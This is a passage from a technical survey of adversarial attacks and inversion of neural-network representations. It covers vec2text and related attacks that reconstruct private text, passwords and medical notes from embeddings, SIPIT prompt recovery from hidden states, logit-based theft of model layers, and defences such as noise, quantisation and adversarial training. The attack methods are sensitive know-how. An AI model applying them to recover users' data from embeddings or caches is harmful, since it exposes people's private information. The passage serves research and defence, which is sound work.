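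Stevinson and colleagues claim, more modestly, that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The small networks support this, provided the overlaps are unequal, as the 120-degree example shows. The researchers expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, so superposition might be the main weakness in networks with little capacity and matter less in others. Older explanations hold that linearity allows small changes to add up, and this account adds that the overlaps help determine which changes add up to a wrong answer. The same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the difference between two class vectors.

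If superposition is the main cause, making networks robust could require much wider layers. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical models in which only a limited number of features are active at once. For a single linear map to recover every possible combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of that number. More elaborate decoding methods need a width roughly proportional to it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 100 active features would require 10,000 dimensions with a linear map and 100 with the more elaborate methods. The linear case matters here because a classification head is a linear map and an attacker can search for the worst combination. Gorton and Lewis accordingly expect an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and the extra capacity that superposition provides, but the networks that became more robust while gaining effective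 features suggest that the trade-off may not apply when a network has spare capacity.

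## What can an attacker recover from a feature vector?

An attacker can try to reconstruct an input from its feature vector without changing any input. This is called inversion, and it is sometimes impossible. The four-input toy network gives some different inputs the same vector, so an attacker can't tell from the vector alone which of them went in. Real attackers can narrow down the candidates because photographs and sentences make up a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. If only one plausible photograph fits a vector, the attacker can pick it out even when many patterns of static also fit.

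### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where φ₀ is the vector they want to invert. The first term measures how far the new image's vector is from φ₀. The second penalises extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards images that look natural, and λ sets its weight. A feature adversary minimises almost the same distance, but has to stay within a small budget of a source image.

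Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) reconstructed 100 photographs from their feature vectors at each layer of a close copy of AlexNet. They measured the error as the distance between the vectors of the photograph and its reconstruction, divided by the average distance between the vectors of different photographs. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and at the last layer it was 8.5%. Images recovered from the convolutional layers were faithful to the photograph but fuzzier at deeper layers. Images recovered from the later, fully connected layers had the right parts in the wrong arrangement. For example, one flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes.

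A low error means that the two images produce nearly the same feature vector, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction is correct. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty a hundred times weaker, the error at the last layer fell to 5.3%, but the reconstructions barely resembled natural images.

*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, a longer version of the study, tested whether AlexNet gave the reconstructions the same labels as the originals. With a suitable penalty, the labels matched more than 80% of the time for most layers. The longer version also inverted VGG-VD-16, a deeper network whose late convolutional layers preserved finer details, such as a fox's nose and eyes.

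### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network f to turn vectors back into images. Training minimises the average of ‖x − f(φ(x))‖² over many photographs, and the function that does this best is

f(φ₀) = E[ x | φ(x) = φ₀ ],

the average of all natural images that have the vector φ₀, weighted by how common they are. If half of them show a black car and half show a white one, the decoder draws a grey car. Blur in the output therefore indicates what the vector leaves open. Training is slow, but each inversion then takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search. The attacker also needs no gradients from the network, only examples of images with their vectors.

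The decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects from every layer of AlexNet, including the last. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search recovered neither from the deepest layers. This is probably because the search accepts any smooth image whose vector is close enough to the target, while the decoder has learned which small differences between vectors correspond to which colours.

A decoder can also infer colours from context. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave it hand-designed features computed from greyscale pictures, it often coloured grass and sky correctly. To test whether AlexNet's vectors contain colour, they took a photograph of a red apple and made green and blue versions. The decoder could recover the colour from the 1,000 class scores alone, including the blue, which it can't have inferred from context because apples aren't normally blue.

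Most of this information was in the scores for the lower-ranked classes. Setting the five highest scores to zero did little harm to the reconstruction, while keeping only those five did much more harm. A service that returns all 1,000 probabilities may therefore reveal far more about a customer's picture than one that returns only the top few. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, replacing all the positive activations with a single fixed number barely changed the result, so the pattern of active neurons held nearly all the recoverable information.

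*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) obtained sharper pictures by also comparing the output with the original in a network's feature space. Some of the added detail may be invented, since different images can fit the same vector equally well.

### Guess, re-embed, correct

Text is harder to search than images because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^144 texts of 32 tokens, far too many to try. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, a method for an attacker who has one embedding e and can query the model φ that produced it. It looks for the text x that gives the highest cosine similarity between φ(x) and e.

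1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess from e.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with φ, which gives ê.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times. In the strongest version (beam search), they keep several candidate texts each time and continue with those whose embeddings are closest to e.

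The table shows how often the final text exactly matched the original for GTR, which is a public embedding model, and for ada-002, which was a commercial OpenAI model at the time.

| Method | GTR, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 correction | 0% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0% | 60.9% | 8.0% |

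The method's success comes almost entirely from repeated correction, with each round using how far off the last guess was and in which direction. Text length is the main limit, although inexact results can still be damaging. Morris and colleagues tried the method on hospital notes in which patients' names had been replaced with fake ones. It recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. In one of the failures, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson", but the recovered note still showed that an infant was on a ventilator.

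*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original trained models and got 94% instead of 92%. It also found that the method is sensitive to text length. The ada-002 model for 32-token texts was not public, so the study used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, and exact recovery of 32-token texts fell from 60.9% to 4.8%. An attacker who doesn't know the length of the hidden text may need several models.

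The same 128-token model recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of hard ones, without any training on passwords. This suggests that embeddings preserve spelling as well as meaning.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on newer commercial models. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed at most five corrections and no beam search. They ignored capitalization and leading and trailing spaces when counting exact matches.

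| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR | 14.8% | 11.1% |

GTR's low rates show how much recovery depends on the setting, since Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of texts from the same model. The newer test used a much shorter search and different texts, so its figures are probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. The health questions may have been easier because many follow a template, such as "What are the symptoms of …", and results on them are weak evidence about real medical records. Training the two language models for OpenAI's embeddings took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which is well within reach of a small criminal group.

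### Attacks that need fewer known pairs

Vec2text learns from millions of texts with their embeddings. Anyone who can query the embedding model can produce these pairs, but an attacker with a stolen database may not have that access. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compare several methods by what they require:

- TEIA needs no access to the model, only a small leaked set of texts with their embeddings, from which it trains a substitute model.
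- ALGEN trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings and learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to those.
- ZSInvert needs no training. A general language model proposes texts, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.
- Zero2Text also needs no leaked pairs, and refines a linear map between the two spaces as it queries the victim's model.

Attackers with less access generally get rougher results. On one set of texts with OpenAI embeddings, TEIA scored 0.22 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

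Most of these attacks require the attacker to know which embedding model the victim uses. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker can identify the model from a search system's results. The attacker sends the system a query, runs the same query through each candidate model on the same public documents, and rules out any model that returns a different set of documents. Strings of random letters can work well as queries. The method requires the victim's model to be among the candidates, but companies often publish which models they offer.

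Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, remove both requirements. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown model M₁ into the space of a model M₂ that the attacker controls. The attacker has no matching pairs and can't query M₁. One small network maps M₁'s embeddings into a shared space, another does the same for M₂'s, and two more map back out. Training combines four goals:

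- Translated embeddings should look like real ones to a separate network, a discriminator, that tries to tell them apart.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return unchanged.
- An embedding u translated to the other model and back should also return unchanged, which keeps ‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖² small, where F₁ and F₂ are the two translations.
- The dot products between pairs of embeddings should be the same after translation as before.

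None of these goals specifies which embeddings belong together, so the system can succeed only if both models arrange texts in a similar way, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no passage in common. They checked how often a translated embedding's nearest neighbour was the correct match. Random guessing would be right about 1 time in 8,000 for the encyclopedia texts and the medical records.

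| Translation | Encyclopedia texts, untranslated | Encyclopedia texts, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because GTE and Stella both build on the language model BERT, and their embeddings already matched without any translation. The other rows are strong evidence that separately designed text models share a lot of structure.

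When embeddings were translated from Granite to GTE, their average cosine similarity to the correct embeddings was 0.85 for both tweets and medical records, but the match rate was 95% for tweets and 8% for medical records. Medical records probably resemble one another so closely that a translation can be close to the correct embedding and still be closer to another patient's. Translation is therefore better at revealing what a document is about than at identifying it. Jha and colleagues were able to classify documents and infer sensitive attributes from translated embeddings. Training was also unstable, and they kept the best of several runs.

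### Protecting stored embeddings

A defence has to disrupt reconstruction while keeping the embeddings useful for search. Morris and colleagues added random noise to each number in a GTR embedding. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction's BLEU score, which measures overlap in short sequences of words, to 13% of its original value. More noise badly damaged both search and reconstruction.

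Geometry may explain why some noise levels hinder reconstruction but leave search usable. If an embedding of 768 numbers has length 1, this noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, which gives the noisy vector a cosine of about 0.96 with the original. In the vec2text experiments, texts already had an average cosine of 0.96 with the target after one correction, so noise of this size hides the differences that guide later corrections. Unrelated documents are usually further apart than that, so a search can still distinguish them.

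Seputis and colleagues got a similar benefit from quantisation, which rounds each number to fit in 8 bits. Search quality in the table runs from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction figures are BLEU scores.

| Text collection | Search quality, original | Search quality, rounded | Reconstruction, original | Reconstruction, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
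| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Rounding embeddings has almost no downside and saves storage, but Seputis and colleagues tested it with inversion models trained on unrounded embeddings. An attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded ones, and the defence is unproven until someone tests that.

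Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that scaling the vectors back to length 1 undoes this. Their own defence, SHAQ, replaces each document's embedding with embeddings of questions the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, a clustering algorithm picks a varied selection, and the database stores their embeddings in random order. A user's search still finds the document if the search resembles one of these questions, but an attacker who inverts a stored vector gets a question rather than the document.

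The text that vec2text recovered from the defended vectors shared on average 27% of its words with the document, by a standard overlap score, and 34% when the attacker knew the defence in full. Feng and colleagues report that search works about as well as in an unprotected system. The owner has to run a language model over every document and store several vectors for each. A generated question can itself be sensitive, for example if it names a patient and a disease.

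### Do different prompts always give different vectors?

Vec2text works on embeddings of short texts, and its failures on longer ones might mean that those embeddings have lost information. In a language model, the vector computed at the last token of a prompt retains the information even when the prompt is long. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to these vectors is almost surely injective, meaning that, with probability 1, no two different prompts share a vector.

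The proof treats the vector r(s; θ) for a prompt s as a function of the model's weights θ. It relies on a property of real-analytic functions, which are functions that equal their own Taylor series around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and their combinations are examples. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which means a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The argument has five steps:

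1. Every component of the model is real-analytic, so for two different prompts s and s′ the function D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖² is too.
2. D is not zero everywhere, because it is possible to choose weights that separate the prompts. If they differ in the last token, for example, the weights can simply pass that token's starting vector through to the end.
3. The weights that make the two prompts collide therefore have no volume. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs together.
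4. Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and the probability of hitting a set with no volume is zero.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none, apart from exceptions that themselves have probability zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

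The first step matters because some activation functions, such as ReLU, aren't real-analytic. A real-analytic function that is zero for every negative number must be zero everywhere, but ReLU is zero for negative numbers and not for positive ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks with ReLU, but Nikolaou and colleagues find that the activation functions in modern language models are real-analytic.

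Someone can still cause collisions deliberately by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. Prompts that differ only in those tokens will then have identical vectors throughout the network. The theorem also doesn't cover rounded weights. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover any model on a real computer, because finite precision allows only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has no volume either.

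Experiments are therefore needed to show that the result holds in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.62 in the last layer and 0.001 in the first. They then took ten prompts with especially close vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not create any either. However, these tests covered a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, since Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^51 prompts of ten tokens, and they did not include prompts deliberately constructed to collide.

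### Recovering a prompt token by token

The theorem guarantees that the information is there but doesn't give a way to extract it. SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extraction algorithm, requires the model's weights and one layer's vectors at every position of the prompt, not just the last. An attacker might get the vectors from a leaked cache, or from a system in which a phone runs the first layers and sends the results to a server.

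In these models, the vector at position t depends only on the first t tokens. The attacker can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the first one, compute its vector, and keep the token that matches. The attacker then fixes the first token and finds the second in the same way, and so on. For ten tokens and Llama's vocabulary of 128,255, this takes at most 1.3 million trials. SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first, and on average it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

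On GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT tolerates noise in the vectors as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Nobody has an efficient method for recovering the exact text from the last vector alone. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits these vectors is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties.

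Słowikowski and Majewski published a variant of SIPIT in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026). SIPIT tests a real token at every step, whereas their method adjusts a vector that doesn't have to match a real token until it produces the right output, then looks for the nearest real tokens. On GPT-2, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the higher recovery rate to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison and was 27 to 47 times faster.

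The errors were mostly in common function words, whose starting vectors lie close together. The method almost perfectly recovered content words, which are the ones an eavesdropper wants. The attacker can also find where the method went wrong by computing, after each choice, how well the chosen token reproduces the stolen vector. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token was wrong than if every token was right.

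### How can a vector identify its input and still be forged?

Earlier experiments gave one photograph almost the same feature vector as another. This is compatible with attacks that recover an input from its vector, and with a proof that every prompt has its own vector. The proof guarantees that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) for different inputs, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between the two vectors. For example, the function f(x) = x/1000 never gives two numbers the same result, but it sends 1 and 2 to 0.001 and 0.002. Anyone who reads the result exactly can recover the number, while a device that rounds to two decimal places gets 0.00 for both.

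A small error in a feature vector doesn't change the label a classification head assigns unless it overcomes the margin between two classes. Sabour and colleagues forged vectors that were close to their targets but not equal to them. An exact comparison would have exposed the forgeries, but the networks nearly always assigned them the target's label.

With text embeddings, too, an attacker can closely match the target vector without recovering the exact text. After 50 corrections without beam search, the embeddings of vec2text's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target GTR embeddings, but fewer than half of the reconstructions matched the original text.

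Image networks can also have exact collisions. Caffenet's last feature vector has far fewer numbers than its input, and no continuous function can map so many freely varying numbers to so few without giving some inputs the same output. Photographs can still be recovered because inversion searches for a natural image that fits the vector. Mahendran and Vedaldi give this explanation and note that forgeries depend on structured noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Inversion is reliable for unmanipulated inputs, but a forger can fool it as well as the classifier, which is why inverting Sabour and colleagues' forged vectors from late layers produced the guide image.

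### What the outputs reveal about the representation

The attacks so far assume that the attacker already has a feature vector. Customers of a commercial language model usually see only its outputs, but those outputs can reveal both the last feature vector and the layer that takes it as input.

In the toy network, the four logits are always (h₁, h₂, −h₁, −h₂). However many inputs an outsider tries, the lists of logits lie in a two-dimensional plane, and this shows that the hidden layer has two neurons. In general, suppose the vocabulary has V tokens and the last feature vector has d numbers. If the attacker collects n lists of logits as the columns of a matrix Z, then

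Z = WH,

where W is the V × d matrix of class vectors and H holds the n feature vectors. The rank of Z, the number of independent directions among its columns, can't exceed d. As the attacker adds more outputs, the rank rises until it reaches d and then stops. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, slightly more than 4,096 lists would be enough, although each has over 128,000 entries.

Standard algebra can then split Z into two factors of the right shape, but not uniquely. For any invertible matrix G,

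WH = (WG)(G⁻¹H).

The attacker learns the class vectors and the feature vectors only up to an unknown linear transformation, which can change lengths and angles. If the service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, every entry in a list is shifted by the same constant, which the attacker can remove by subtracting one entry from all the others.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that the feature vectors of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 numbers, and they put the cost of such an attack at under $1,000. Because each model has its own subspace, they could also identify which model had produced a single full list of outputs, and detect some kinds of unannounced updates. Knowing the subspace also makes further outputs cheaper to obtain, because d well-chosen logits determine all the rest.

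An attacker can also recover the prompt from a model's outputs. Elaasar and Lopes cite later work by Morris and colleagues that reconstructs prompts from a language model's next-token probabilities. This is less surprising given that a full list of logits encodes the last feature vector.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that extracted one complete layer of a commercial model. The paper calls this the first theft of precise information about a deployed transformer. It identifies no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and leaves open whether such attacks are more dangerous than training a copy on the model's answers. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder.

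## Does training against attacks change the feature vectors?

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to what a network learns from. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss on clean inputs low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low after the worst change within the perturbation budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

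Here Δ is the set of changes the budget allows, and E is the average over inputs x with labels y. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the defender minimises what the attacker maximises. Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly for a deep network, so training uses the change that projected gradient descent (PGD) finds. In outline, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, train on CIFAR-10 as follows:

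1. Take a batch of images and add a random change to each, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. Bartoldson and colleagues also count the clean images, to balance the two kinds of accuracy.
4. Keep the images fixed and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

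The next batch faces a new attack, built for the updated weights.

In the four-input toy network, FGSM changed (0.60, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.57, 0.53, 0.08, 0.02), which raised the loss from 0.96 to 1.02. Part of this increase comes from x3, which has a weight of −1 in the first hidden neuron. With a step size of 0.1, training on the attacked input moves that weight towards zero by 0.0062, while training on the clean input moves it by 0.0037. Because the attack raises x3, training on the attacked input does more to weaken the connection that the attack exploited. But training on inputs from class 3 moves the same weight the other way, and a network with only two hidden neurons can't accommodate both changes.

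### What robustness costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category as of July 2026. The last column covers only robust networks for which someone has published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design.

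| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy, best ordinary network | Average drop in clean accuracy, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

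We would expect this drop in clean accuracy if ordinary networks rely on useful but fragile patterns, because a robust network can't use them.

Progress in training networks to resist attacks has slowed. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in the six years after Mądry and colleagues' first network. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the current records are at least a year and a half old.

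Adversarial training is also expensive. Ten attack steps make each training iteration about nine times as costly as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10, a record at the time, with 300 million computer-generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To estimate how much further this approach could go, they trained many networks and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

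where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. On this estimate, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations. The forecast assumes current training methods, and a better method could change it.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the attack changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also failed to give the expected label to about 10% of attacked images for this reason.

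### Vectors that turn back into pictures

Sabour and colleagues had used invisible changes to give photographs the feature vectors of unrelated photographs. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried this on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the classifier ResNet-50. They changed a source image, at first without limit, to match its last feature vector to that of a guide image. With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the source, but with the adversarially trained network it looked like the guide, whichever source they started from.

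The next experiment limited the length of the change to the source. The ordinary network's vector came close to the target after a small change, but the robust network's vector didn't until the change was much larger than the limit used in training. Adversarial training therefore makes feature adversaries much harder to build, even though it only penalises wrong labels.

Earlier attempts to reconstruct a picture from its feature vector by gradient descent needed a penalty on unnatural pictures, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues used no such penalty, and their method also recovered pictures from classes absent from the training data. When they moved in a straight line from one photograph's vector to another's and reconstructed pictures from the points in between, the pictures changed gradually from one subject to the other and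 didn't look like two overlaid photographs.

Single entries of the robust vectors also correspond to visible features. Engstrom and colleagues changed an image to increase one entry, φ(x)_i, as much as possible. In the robust network, increasing a given entry produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the entry most. In the ordinary network, the results tended to look meaningless. They also used this method to edit photographs, stopping as soon as the chosen entry was larger than all the others. This added stripes or red limbs to the picture while preserving its original content.

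*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) offers the explanation that a network whose loss stays low for every change in the set Δ must have learned to ignore those changes. Ordinary networks' gradients look like noise to people, while robust networks' gradients follow edges and other visible features. Moving an image far enough along a robust network's gradient makes it look like it belongs to another class.

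The result holds for newer models too. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, adjusted a noisy grey image to increase the cosine similarity between its embedding and a photograph's. They got noise with ordinary CLIP, but with adversarially trained CLIP they recovered the photograph's subject, colours and some small lettering from an embedding of 640 numbers. Recovering images this way is useful for studying a model, but it could also help someone who has stolen a database of embeddings. A thief who also had the model's weights would need only gradient descent, not a specially trained decoder.

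### Do robust networks see what people see?

Engstrom and colleagues mostly judged their pictures by eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested a similar claim with about 20 people per experiment. They adjusted random noise until it produced activations at a chosen layer that matched a photograph's, then asked people to sort the resulting pictures into 16 categories. For the last layers of ordinary networks, people did little better than guessing. Adversarial training made the pictures much more recognisable, while training with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not. But even with adversarial training, pictures matched at late layers were harder to recognise than real photographs.

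More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable pictures. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, and people recognised one network's pictures much more often than the other's. They conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the pictures recognisable.

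Adversarial training can bring a model's judgments of similarity closer to people's. Croce and colleagues used a test in which people had chosen which of two pictures was more like a third. On clean pictures, one version of CLIP agreed with people's choices 85.1% of the time before adversarial training and 91.1% after it, although the same training reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming objects.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

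The four classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because on every picture the two classifiers gave different answers and people had to pick one of them. Rates near 50% are therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. It is more informative that none of the four did much better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that divide robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

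### Forty-eight small networks

Two networks can have the same accuracy under attack even if the attack moves their feature vectors by very different amounts. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) examined this in 48 small networks trained on MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 were trained against one of three attacks at one of five budgets, with three random starts for each combination.

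The researchers computed 64-number feature vectors for clean and attacked digits and mapped them into three dimensions. Displacement is the average distance between a clean digit and its attacked version, divided by the typical distance between two clean digits. The researchers also checked how often an attacked digit's clean version was among its ten nearest clean neighbours.

The networks trained against the attack labelled L-infinity lost the least accuracy when facing the attack they had trained against. But at the three larger budgets for which the paper gives figures, they had the largest displacement of the defended networks, at 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233, and the clean version was among the ten nearest neighbours for only 77%, 55% and 30% of digits. Networks trained with FGSM had the smallest displacement and the best neighbour scores.

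Much of this disagreement comes from attacks of unequal strength. If g is the gradient at the input, the attacks add

- FGSM: ε · sign(g)
- L-infinity: ε · g / ‖g‖∞
- L2: ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

Suppose the gradient g is (4, 2, −1) and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the input by (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), while the L-infinity attack changes it by (0.1, 0.05, −0.025). The L-infinity attack moves only the input value with the largest gradient by the full ε. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM but only 5.5 to the L-infinity attack. The L-infinity networks therefore trained against a weak attack and passed an easy test.

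When all the networks face the same attack, both measures rank them in the same order. The table shows the results for FGSM at the largest budget.

| Training | Accuracy lost to FGSM | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Against the L-infinity attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

How effective each defence appears still depends on the measure. Training against the L-infinity attack removed 28% of the displacement but only 16% of the accuracy loss. A vector can move less than before and still cross a class boundary. No defended network had a larger displacement than the undefended one in any comparison, so the results don't show that adversarial training makes vectors less stable.

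All three attacks take a single step, which limits what we can conclude. Training against single-step attacks can produce a network that resists one large step but not several small ones, and the FGSM networks became unstable at large perturbation budgets. The networks were also tiny, and distances in a three-dimensional map depend partly on the mapping method.

### Are robust networks easier to take apart?

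Adversarial training seems to leave fewer overlapping features in some networks, which might make the remaining computation easier to trace. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this on copies of GPT-2 Small trained on the same billion tokens, with and without attacks. The attacks raised the loss by 1.64 in the ordinary copy and by 0.36 in the robust copy chosen for the main comparison.

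Both copies still completed sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name more than 99% of the time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust copy's vectors with 2.65% less error than the ordinary copy's. The task activated 1,196 autoencoder features in the robust copy and 1,612 in the ordinary one.

Elimadi then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Let Y be the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. If only k connections carry their normal values, and the rest carry values from a prompt with the names swapped, the circuit's faithfulness is

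F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_normal − Y_swapped).

A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right name. The copies needed the following numbers of connections, out of 32,491.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the numbers are approximate. The robust copy's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust copies that passed his checks and with a second collection of training text. The robust copy was much easier to analyze when the goal was a nearly complete account of the task, but no easier when a rough account was enough.

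On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, making the model more robust also lowered its score, from 0.671 to 0.442. It is not yet known whether larger models or more complicated tasks show the same pattern.

### Training on the vectors themselves

Attackers can't change a word by a tiny amount, so Elimadi attacked the vectors that GPT-2 looks up for each token. He ran ten steps of PGD on these vectors, moving each by at most 5% to 10% of their average length. Training then minimised

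(1 − α) · clean loss + α · attacked loss,

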